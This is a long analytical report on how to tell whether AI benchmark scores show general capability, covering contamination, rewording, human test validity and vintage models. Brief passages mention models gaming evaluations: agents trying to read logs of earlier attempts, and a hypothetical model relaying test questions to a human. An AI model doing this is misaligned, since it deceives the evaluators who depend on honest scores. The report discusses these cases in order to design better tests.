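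This is a convincing answer to Block's example. Shieber claims only that the possibility of a giant table is no practical reason to doubt that a machine that passes the Turing test is intelligent, and doesn't claim to have shown that it is.

The reply depends on the questions being random and secret. Shieber describes the "cooked demo", in which the tester asks only what the developer has prepared for. The transcript looks as impressive as a real one, so a later reader has to trust the person who asked the questions. Someone reading a company's benchmark score for its own model is in much the same position. Shieber also gives a six-line program that can pass two Turing tests at once by forwarding each judge's messages to the other, as Jones did with the chess moves. A model with unrestricted internet access could similarly send its questions to a person, so the harness has to prevent this.

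### The same argument for a real model

The size argument also applies at scales much smaller than the universe. Suppose a game has ten steps, the tester can make any of 100 moves at each step, and the correct reply depends on all the tester's moves so far. The game has 100^10, or 10^20, possible paths. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Even at one bit per path, it could store only about one path in six million. If the tester played 1,000 games with random moves, almost certainly none of them would follow a stored path from start to finish.

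Counting the possible paths through a game can make it look much harder to memorise than it is. If the player has 100 options on each of ten turns, and the game always begins and responds in the same way, there are 10^20 paths. But the player needs to store only one winning path, which takes fewer than 70 bits.

A fixed benchmark has the same weakness. If it has 1,000 questions, each with a whole-number answer between 0 and 999, the answer key takes up about 10,000 bits, or slightly more than a kilobyte. The size argument works only if the tester draws new tasks from a very large space.

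### A small program can cover a large space

Shieber's argument rules out pure storage, but a system can avoid storage and still be extremely narrow. A program that can only add is an example. There are about 10^100 ways to choose two 50-digit numbers to add, so no computer could store all the answers, but a few lines of code can calculate any of them. If a tester draws 1,000 of these sums at random and the program gets every one right, Hoeffding's bound puts its true score above 95% at the usual confidence level. This is good evidence that the program can do nearly all of these sums and isn't looking up the answers.

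A large space of questions can therefore show that a system calculates its answers, but the calculation may not be general. The ten-step game has the same problem. If the correct reply were the tester's latest move plus one, a one-line program would win on all 10^20 paths.

Shieber's own case is less vulnerable because his judge may ask about anything, and it's hard to imagine how a short program that works only for one family of questions could handle every topic. Most benchmarks lack this protection because their topic and format are fixed and developers can train for them.

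Open conversation can also mislead, because human judges don't choose their questions at random. Block describes a program of about two hundred lines, written by Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitates a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If someone types a sentence containing "father", the program might ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. The program did well because people tended to make the kind of remark it could handle, but it rarely fooled anyone for long if they were trying to find its limits.

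A test can detect a specialised procedure only if it includes tasks on which that procedure would fail. The tester therefore needs some idea of what the procedure might be, and of what the system could do if it had the general ability instead.

### What is a higher score supposed to mean?

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators should openly state a theory of capability. They think every score already depends on one, though usually nobody has written it down.

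Their starting example is a program that detects a rare disease. If one person in a thousand has the disease, a program that labels everybody healthy is 99.9% accurate and finds no patients. Nobody would consider it capable, because everyone knows what the program is for, so evaluators use other measures, such as the share of real cases it finds. A general-purpose language model has no single purpose that would determine which measure to use. One question in a broad benchmark may require factual recall, reading and several kinds of reasoning, so when the score goes up, it's unclear which of these has improved.

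Most benchmarks report average accuracy. Jo and Wilson point out that an average treats every question as equally informative and every mistake as random noise. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for testing people, estimates ability from both the number of correct answers and the difficulty of the questions. Under this theory, two models with the same accuracy can have different abilities.

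Jo and Wilson applied several theories to the same answers from seven small open models. One Qwen model was equally accurate at spotting sarcasm and at deciding whether any of five words belonged to a category. But its estimated ability was lower for sarcasm because the category questions were harder.

The choice of theory also changed what the models seemed to be good at. In one analysis, weak social reasoning was the only possible explanation for poor film recommendations. Another analysis of the same answers added knowledge of the world as a separate skill, which could explain some of the poor recommendations, and the models' estimated social reasoning rose markedly.

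Another hidden assumption is that the wording of the questions doesn't matter. Jo and Wilson reworded each question 20 times and found that accuracy on the original wording could differ from the average by as much as 15 points. On questions about causation, a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one with the original wording and lost to it after rewording. These models had one to seven billion parameters, and differences were generally smaller in a brief trial with GPT-4.1, so current models may be less sensitive to wording. Even so, if one team writes 1,000 questions in its own style, the sampling margin of 4.3 points applies at best to questions in that style.

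Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators record what a higher score should mean, what skills the tasks involve, which sources of variation they held fixed or averaged over, and whether the conclusion still holds under another plausible theory. They consider the objections that benchmarks are quick engineering tools and that only predictions about real use matter. They answer that stating the assumptions would still prevent misreadings when people reuse a score to support larger claims. A company choosing a model for one job could reasonably skip the card and test which model does the job better. The card is harder to skip for a claim about generalisation, because there is no single job to check the score against.

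The card doesn't settle which theory is right, and Jo and Wilson say that none is strictly better than the others. Two evaluators could each fill it in honestly and reach different conclusions about the same model, but a reader could see why they disagreed.

### Results that do not join up

A stated theory still has to connect a benchmark to tasks outside it, often through several separate studies. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) examines these connections using projectibility, which concerns whether evidence from observed cases justifies a particular claim about unobserved ones.

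The idea comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. It also fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The two hypotheses disagree only about emeralds that nobody examines before that date, so examining more emeralds before then can't decide between them.

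Benchmarks have more ordinary versions of this problem. Reynolds notes that a high score on legal questions fits equally well with the model being good at legal reasoning in general and with it being good at legal questions when someone supplies the relevant text. A thousand more questions with supplied text would make the score more precise but wouldn't help to choose between these hypotheses. Adding mathematics and coding doesn't necessarily help either, because all the tasks might still be short, use familiar formats and resemble the training data.

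Reynolds then argues that two well-supported inferences may not combine into a third. In one invented example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant text, and a separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in a research tool's drafts. These results do not show that the reviewed documents are reliable. If the tool fails to find an important case for 20% of requests, a fifth of the final documents are seriously defective, even though both percentages are correct. The benchmark did not test searching, and the lawyers were checking for false citations, not missing ones.

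Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieved text from trusted databases. Reynolds cites an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues in which two leading tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Wherever one study is supposed to lead to the next, Reynolds recommends looking for such gaps by comparing the system tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period covered. In the legal example, the system, the cases and the outcome change between the two studies.

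Matching all five isn't always enough. Suppose a weak system and a strong system draft documents for the same requests. The weak one makes 90 errors, mostly invented citations, and reviewers catch 88. The strong one makes 10, mostly missing cases, and reviewers catch 2. Reviewers therefore catch 90% of all the errors. If that rate applied to each system, the weak one would leave 9 errors and the strong one 1, but they actually leave 2 and 8. Reynolds describes this kind of failure, without these numbers, and attributes it to averaging over a relevant difference, which here is the type of error.

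A firm can avoid much of this by testing the finished documents directly. In Reynolds's terms, the local study then replaces the inference from the benchmark rather than confirming it. This is sensible for a law firm, but someone who wants to show that a system generalises can't do the same, because nobody can test every possible use.

Reynolds doesn't claim to solve Goodman's puzzle, and some rival hypothesis will always fit the results. Most rivals, like grue, aren't worth testing. The useful ones describe a specific way a system could have passed without the general ability, such as recalling stored answers, using a procedure for one family of tasks or relying on supplied text. The tester can then draw new tasks from cases where the general and narrow hypotheses predict different results.

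Sampling mathematics can test a suitable rival to the claim that a model generalises. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that the model depends on supplied text and would complete fewer than half of the legal requests that require it to search for the law itself. A tester draws 200 such requests at random, and the model completes 150. If the hypothesis were true, the chance of completing at least 150 would be less than one in 70 billion, by Hoeffding's bound. That is enough to reject the hypothesis, but the model might still depend on something else that all 200 requests have in common.

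## Why short tests work for people, and whether they work for models

An hour-long reasoning test predicts to some extent how well a job applicant will do the job, though less well than psychologists believed until recently. Hoeffding's bound gives no reason to expect this, because the questions aren't a random sample of the work. In a typical question, the applicant sees a row of shapes and picks the next one, which hardly any job involves. The reasons the test still predicts job performance depend on facts about people that may not hold for models.

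### What an hour of testing predicts

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at arithmetic and at picturing how a shape would look from behind. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single number for each person that accounts for much of what their scores share. A person's score on one test can therefore give a rough idea of how they would do on many others.

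Short tests work for people partly because people are so alike. They have the same kind of brain, and nearly all of them grew up among other people and learned a language. Test-makers can leave out whatever every applicant can do. No employer checks whether an applicant will remember the next day what a manager explained, because almost any adult who can finish a reasoning test can do that too.

To find out whether a score forecasts anything, researchers have to test people and then measure how they do later. The result is the test's predictive validity, the degree to which its scores forecast a later outcome that matters. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. A bet makes these numbers easier to picture. Suppose someone picks two people at random and bets that the one with the higher test score will do better later. If both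 measures follow a bell curve and the correlation is r, the chance of winning is:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of 0 wins half the time, and a correlation of 0.5 wins two times in three.

Intelligence tests predict school grades fairly well. In 2015 Bettina Roth and colleagues pooled 240 samples with about 105,000 pupils and estimated the correlation between test scores and grades at 0.54. At that correlation, if you pick two pupils at random, the one with the higher test score also has the higher grades 68% of the time.

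Job performance is harder to predict. The standard estimate of its correlation with cognitive test scores was long 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cut it to 0.31. Both estimates rest on data from the twentieth century. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) then pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and estimated 0.22. With these revisions, the estimated chance that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people does the job better fell from 67% to 60% and then to 57%.

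Much of the argument is about corrections to the raw correlation, which was 0.16 in the newer studies. Supervisors' ratings are a noisy measure of performance, and this lowers the correlation. If two supervisors' ratings of the same workers correlate at only 0.5, even a test that measured performance perfectly could not correlate with one supervisor's ratings above 0.71, the square root of 0.5. Dividing 0.16 by 0.71 to correct for the noise gives about 0.23.

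The other correction is for range restriction. If a firm hires only high scorers, its employees differ less in ability than its applicants did, which lowers the correlation. Researchers try to undo this by estimating how much variation the hiring removed. Sackett and his co-authors argued that earlier reviews had overcorrected. Many of the underlying studies were of people who already had the job and had mostly been hired without that test, so there was little lost variation to restore. Critics reply that people tend to end up in jobs that suit their ability, which narrows the range even when nobody tests them.

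Researchers also disagree about which measure of job performance tests should predict. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites US Army data in which general ability correlated at 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers, but at 0.65 with soldiers' general proficiency. The Army measured proficiency with hands-on tasks and written questions, so the higher correlation partly reflects one test predicting another. The disagreement continues, with a 2025 reply by Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues titled *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

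Even by the lower estimates, the tests still have some value, and Sackett and his co-authors consider selection tests useful. But tests of general ability are no longer the best predictor. HumRRO's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* summarises the revised ranking, in which tests of job knowledge have a validity of 0.40, samples of the actual work 0.33, and tests of general ability 0.31.

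These figures came from following up tens of thousands of people, and nobody could have worked them out by reading the test questions. Even with that much data, the estimate for jobs fell by more than half in 25 years.

### A law graduate and a language model take the bar exam

American law graduates take the bar exam to get a licence to practise. It usually lasts two days and consists mostly of multiple-choice questions and essays. In 2023 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated version with a score in around the top 10% of candidates.

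A graduate with that score would probably make a decent junior lawyer. The exam doesn't test whether candidates can interview a client, notice that the client has left something out, or keep track of a case for six months. A law firm can assume most of these abilities, because people who have learned that much law can usually also hold a conversation and remember what happened last week.

The same inference can fail for a model in two ways. First, the high score may have a different cause. There is a huge body of past questions, sample answers and preparation courses for the exam. A graduate reads a small part of it and forgets most of the wording, while a model may have trained on nearly all of it. Even if the model hasn't stored the exact question, it can piece together an answer from similar ones. Second, the model may lack the untested abilities even if it reasons through every question.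 For example, a model that writes an excellent essay on contract law may start the next conversation with no memory of the client.

Either possibility removes the usual reasons for thinking the model would be a good lawyer, but doesn't show that it would be a bad one. A tester therefore has to look for other evidence.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes what to look for in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a talk she gave at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. She says that studies reporting benchmark scores almost always give only the accuracy and leave out four checks:

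- Consistency: how often the system gives the same answer when the tester repeats the question.
- Robustness: whether it copes with changes that would make no difference to a person.
- Generalisation: whether it also does well on other benchmarks for the same ability, which is a narrower use of the word than elsewhere in this report.
- Mechanism: how it arrives at its answers.

A tester giving a model the bar exam could ask each question twenty times, change the names and the order of the facts, and add legal questions from other sources. The tester could also remove the one fact that decides a case to see whether the model's conclusion changes. All of this would take at most a few days.

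Mitchell and Martha Lewis ran this kind of robustness check on an earlier study, which had found that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several tests of analogy. In one test, the string abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change pqrs in the same way. Mitchell and Lewis repeated it with made-up alphabets, some with the letters in a different order and some with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse. Those models are several generations old, so the result is poor evidence about current ones, but the same check can be used on any model.

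Checking how a model reaches its answers is harder. Mitchell's group gave OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models simple puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another, and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When their grids were correct, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' other rules fitted the examples without using the idea that the puzzle was meant to test. This evidence is indirect, because a model may not have used the rule it stated, but the difference would not have been visible from accuracy alone.

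Psychologists who study animals and babies have long needed such checks, because they can't assume that their subjects think like adults. The standard cautionary example is Clever Hans, a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official investigation judged his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been stopping when he saw tiny changes in the questioner's expression.

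It can take years to rule out such explanations. In 2007 researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill only in the helpful scenes, and found that babies chose whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. The original team disputed this in 2015, and in 2024 a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI researchers too rarely test and dispute each other's findings in this way. She seems to be right, although models are often obsolete before a second group could complete such a reply.

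### Giving a model the whole battery

A more direct response to the bar exam problem is to test all the other abilities instead of assuming the system has them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of analysing how human test scores vary together. The list has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score.

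| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

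Several newer models have appeared since, including GPT-6 Astra, so the 57% describes the state of AI in 2025.

The most useful result is that both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new, such as a story, a procedure or a user's preferences, and remember it later. Employers never bother to check for a similar ability in people.

The total is harder to interpret. A model could reach 90% while still scoring zero on memory, and a person with the same profile would be unable to live alone. Equal weights make sense for measuring breadth, but they let a high mathematics score offset a low memory score. The ten domains also come from research on people, and a model's abilities may not divide the same way.

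Hendrycks and colleagues provide a list of abilities and sample tasks instead of a fixed dataset, and testers can use the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to train for, but two careful testers could reach different percentages for the same model. They also say that the score doesn't directly predict automation. The score describes what a model can do on tests, but it lacks the follow-up evidence that makes human tests valuable.

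### Predicting success from what a task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rated questions and models on the same scales to try to predict which questions a model would answer correctly (*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, *Nature*, 2026). For example, a model with a logical reasoning ability of 2 will probably fail a question that demands level 4.

The 2025 preprint sets out 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is, which helps to detect contamination, and how much work it involves. Ten easy sums are more work than one but need no more mathematical ability. A question can have a high level on one rubric and a low level on another. The preprint describes a classic puzzle in which Sally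 leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look. This puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of five people. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models and worked out each model's ability on each scale, roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

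The ratings explain some confusing results. One mid-sized DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, although both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. Its ability on the relevant scales was a little above 4, while typical GSM8K questions require 2 or less and the hard OlymMATH questions require 4 or 5. Someone who saw only one of those scores could have greatly overestimated or underestimated the model's mathematical ability.

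The ratings also showed that each of the 20 benchmarks failed to cover a good range of the abilities it was meant to test, relied heavily on other abilities, or both. One benchmark used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, to test reasoning and reading comprehension. By the researchers' criteria, its questions varied enough in how much knowledge they demanded, but not in how much reasoning or reading comprehension. A model's high score on it may therefore depend on knowledge that test-makers could take for granted in law school applicants.

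To test prediction, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model to estimate its chance of answering a question correctly. The program used the question's ratings, plus one for how hard the answer was to guess. They measured success with AUROC, which is how often the program gives a higher chance to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does a benchmark average, because it assigns every question the same chance.

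The average AUROC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on entire tasks that the program had not trained on, and 0.75 on entire unseen benchmarks. A Llama model that learned to predict success directly from the text matched the ratings on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on unseen tasks and much further on unseen benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy, but this appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions. The preprint gives GPT-4o an AUROC of 0.85 on unseen tasks.

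GPT-4o, which rated the questions, was also the most predictable model. This is probably not because it rated them, since it was also the most predictable under the two comparison methods, which didn't use its ratings.

This is the best evidence in this section that a short test of a model can support conclusions about unfamiliar tasks. But all of the questions came from text benchmarks, so the study shows that some benchmark questions predict results on others, and doesn't directly show how a model would perform over six months in a law firm. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers had too few very hard questions to find the limits of the best models. In the preprint, predictions on unseen benchmarks worsened mainly for the reasoning models, which are the closest to today's systems.

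### Do models have a general factor?

Scores on different benchmarks also correlate across models, usually strongly. If these correlations meant the same thing for models as they do for people, one good benchmark could replace many, and testers would hardly need 18 scales.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate professional work or multi-step computer tasks, measure anything that eight others, which are more academic, do not. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The main analysis used the 96 model configurations (each a model at one effort setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis and reported the hypotheses that failed.

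The structural test checked whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Twelve benchmarks give 12 units of variation to explain, and the largest factor explained 9.53 of them, or 79%. A factor counted only if it explained more than a factor from random data of the same size usually would. For a second factor, that threshold was 1.57 units, but it explained only 0.91. The result was the same after adjusting for each model's release date, so by this test the economic benchmarks measure nothing separate from the others.

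The predictive test involved predicting each model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other eleven, for each benchmark in turn. A simple average of the eleven explained 77.1% of the variation in the economic scores, and using three factors raised this to 80.8%. The gain is small but larger than chance would explain, so by this test there is more than one thing to measure.

The tests give different results mainly because they set different standards. A new factor has to stand out from random noise, which is difficult with only 96 configurations, while a prediction can improve through patterns too small to count as factors. The three factors also improved predictions for the academic benchmarks, so the extra information isn't specifically economic. The gain disappeared, and even reversed, with decision-tree methods, although these predicted worse overall. Zhu recommends running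 both tests and saying which one a claim rests on. Neither test includes any real work, so neither can show whether the economic benchmarks predict performance on it.

The large first factor may also reflect something other than an ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary, arithmetic and shoe size correlate strongly because all three increase with age, so a factor analysis would find a big general factor that is mostly age. Similarly, newer models usually have more computing power and better data behind them, which improves their scores on almost everything. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. Removing the effect of date cut the factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few configurations the true drop could be anywhere from nothing to 33 points. Size has a similar effect. Zhu cites a study of 591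 models in which the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters.

Shared training data can also produce a common factor. Developers train on much of the same public text, which covers law, chemistry and programming. A company that collects more of this text and cleans it better will raise its model's scores in all three subjects, even if the model uses separate tricks for each. If the text also includes answers to many benchmarks, this contamination will raise the scores on those benchmarks together.

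Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. Spearman thought that the general factor reflected a single mental power, while Godfrey Thomson showed that many small, overlapping abilities would produce the same correlations. Employers don't have to settle this, because they can rely on follow-up studies, and the next applicants will be much like the last. People who test models can't assume the next models will resemble the last. The ADeLe Team points out in *Nature* that factor analysis needs a stable population, while the population of models changes every few months. Factor analysis also finds only abilities that vary within the sample. If every model lacks long-term memory, memory will not appear as a factor, however much it matters for the job.

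The number of factors researchers report varies accordingly. Zhou and colleagues' supplement contrasts one study that found one factor with another that found three, and Zhu mentions a third study that found eight. These studies used different models, benchmarks and rules for counting factors, so each number reflects a particular collection of models more than machine intelligence.

### Measuring breadth instead of intelligence

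Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think that testers should stop looking for an underlying intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for models: generality, that a system should do well on many tasks; stability, that a fixed set of tasks is enough to judge it by; and realism, that intelligence is a real property that explains the results. They want to keep only generality and measure how broadly and reliably a model performs.

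Part of their evidence is that models with higher scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles don't always do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This shows that the two rankings differ, but popularity is a questionable measure of competence. Their better argument is that an average score doesn't show which tasks a model fails. A model that fails only trivial tasks might have the same score as one that fails only the hardest. They therefore want testers to plot success against difficulty. A model whose success falls consistently as tasks get harder is more predictable than one whose failures are scattered across difficulty levels.

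The plot is more useful than their formula for generality, which can give a model a lower score for solving harder problems. The formula divides 1 by the spread of a model's successes over the difficulty scale. Suppose one model solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing beyond, and another does the same up to difficulty 4. The second model's successes cover a wider range, so its generality is 0.43, compared with 1.22 for the first.

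Dhar and colleagues also define a model's generality as its expected performance over an environment of tasks, each with some probability of coming up. This definition works for a company that knows roughly what its staff will ask for, but not for a claim about unfamiliar tasks, because there is no list of all tasks to draw from.

They claim that assuming an underlying intelligence adds nothing to the observed curve of success against difficulty. They may be right about a single intelligence, but the general scales are a counterexample to the broader idea that testers don't need underlying abilities. Ratings of what each question demands predicted success on unseen benchmarks better than methods that used only the question's text. A tester can use such abilities without believing they are real things inside the model, as long as the predictions hold for new models.

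## Making sure the task was not in the training data

A correct answer is weak evidence of generalisation if the model could have repeated it from its training data. To rule this out, testers can keep their questions secret, write them after the model's knowledge cutoff, alter public questions, or control the training data themselves. Controlling the data gives the strongest guarantee, but it requires training a new model, while the other methods work on any finished model.

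### Secret questions

According to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*, an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in classical physics, quantum mechanics and cosmology. Nobody had published the solutions, so the model presumably couldn't have copied them. It could still have pieced together its answers from similar published problems, as a model might on the bar exam.

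It is also hard to keep test questions secret. A model such as GPT-6 Astra runs on its developer's computers, so a tester has to send the questions there. After the first run, the tester relies on the developer not to train on them.

Another drawback of secrecy is that fewer people can check the questions. In the physics trial, some of the model's answers differed from the experts' solutions, and when the researchers rechecked the working, they found small calculation errors in some of those solutions. Widely used tests contain errors too. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a Yale-led team that reviewed 250 supposedly wrong answers to physics benchmarks and found only 12 real physics errors. The team also found ambiguous definitions, incorrect reference answers and graders that rejected correct responses. After the corrections, one model's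 score on the CritPt benchmark rose from about 32% to 94.4%. But the higher score covers only the 54 problems the team kept, and a problem counted as solved if any of four attempts was right, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from the corrections.

### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from public projects, had both contamination and faulty marking. The model receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and writes a fix, which test cases then check. The original programmers' fixes are also public, so a model may have trained on them.

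On 23 February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had test cases that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems, and it concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

Contamination raises scores and faulty test cases lower them, so the two errors can partly cancel out without making the score more accurate. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the set, so a model that wrote a correct fix every time might score only about 84%.

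Faulty test cases can also let a model pass by remembering the answer. Suppose a test case calls a new function by a name that appears in the original fix but not in the problem description. A programmer working from the description would probably pick another name and fail, while a model that remembered the fix would use the expected name and pass. Passing is therefore a warning sign that the fix was in the training data, although a model might also guess the name from the project's usual style.

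The two faults need different remedies. New problems would remove the contamination but could have equally bad test cases, and improving the test cases would not remove the contamination.

### Questions newer than the model

Testers can avoid contamination without keeping their questions secret by asking about events after the model's knowledge cutoff. In 2025, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested testing a model on a recent discovery that it should not know about yet, to see whether it starts asking the right questions.

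This method depends on knowing the cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that a model's effective cutoff can differ from the one its developer reports. A developer may add newer material in a later round of training, and a harness with web access lets the model look up material from after the cutoff. A discovery published after the cutoff may also be in the training data, because researchers have often spent a year describing it in talks and preprints before a journal publishes it.

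A question from March 2026 is new to a model with a training cutoff in January 2026 but may not be new to its successor. Using the same questions to measure progress between the two models may therefore give the successor an advantage. Avoiding this requires new questions of equal difficulty.

The answers to unsolved mathematical problems cannot be in the training data, because nobody has found them. Invented worlds with hidden rules also avoid this problem, although ARIA (2026), a British research agency, found that AI agents in such a world sometimes tried to read the logs of earlier attempts.

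### Altered questions

If a model has memorised a question, changing the question should lower its score. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of new problems that matched the style and difficulty of the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the best models of the time hardly dropped. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's wording tended to drop further, as would be expected if they had seen its problems in training.

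Later that year Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned GSM8K questions into templates, called GSM-Symbolic, so they could change the names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions. The researchers then added a remark that sounded relevant but made no difference to the answer, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-preview did well with new numbers but lost about 17 points with the added remarks. These models are now old, and neither result is good evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

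A drop in score after questions are rewritten doesn't prove that a model had memorised the originals. Luo and colleagues ran a more recent check with HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. They selected questions about fairly timeless activities and had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrite some of them as if they came from before 1800. For example, baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. The score of Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

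Qwen's drop suggests contamination, but at least part of it may have come from unfamiliar prose. Luo and colleagues also tested two models that had trained only on old books, and the same rewriting raised their scores by about 4 points each. The rewriting had changed the style of English as well as the details, and models did better with the style closer to their training data. A tester who alters questions needs a comparison like this to show that the new versions aren't simply harder.

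A famous scientific discovery is harder to disguise, because the model may recognise it in any wording. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without their technical terms and asks models to find the solutions again. Removing the terms prevents a model from matching keywords, but a puzzle about a clock that runs slow on a fast spaceship would still suggest relativity to anyone who had studied it.

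*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that asking a modern model to behave as if it had an earlier training cutoff doesn't reliably remove what it learned from later text. To be confident that a model doesn't know about relativity, a tester needs one that was trained without any text mentioning relativity.

### Models that have read only old text

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie, a vintage model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases published before 1931. They chose that date because American copyright on works from 1930 had just expired.

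They also trained a second model with the same architecture and the same amount of computation, but on modern web pages. Comparing the two helps to separate the effect of the training text from the effect of the model's design. Talkie did worse than the modern model on standard tests, although removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

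Luo and colleagues built their own vintage model, TypewriterLM, with a 1913 cutoff, and compared several models on two multiple-choice tests. One of them, ARC-Easy, consists of school science questions and is unrelated to the ARC-AGI games. Random guessing would score about 25% on either test.

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 32.3% |
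| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

Talkie is about as good as GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. Vintage models are therefore poor subjects for a test of advanced reasoning, but they can be given tasks that are extremely new to them.

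### Can a model from 1930 learn Python?

Digital computers didn't exist in 1930, and the programming language Python appeared in 1991. Levine and colleagues gave vintage models HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and the models had to learn the language from the prompt. The models made 100 attempts at each problem, and the researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct.

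This is a generous rule. If a model's chance of success on each attempt is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is:

1 − (1 − p)^100

Given 100 attempts at a problem, a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would solve it at least once 63% of the time, and a model with a 0.1% chance would still do so about 10% of the time.

Even so, the vintage models solved few problems and did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web. The vintage models' results improved slowly but steadily as the researchers used more computation. The researchers' chart stops at 25%, so apparently even the web-trained models failed most of the problems.

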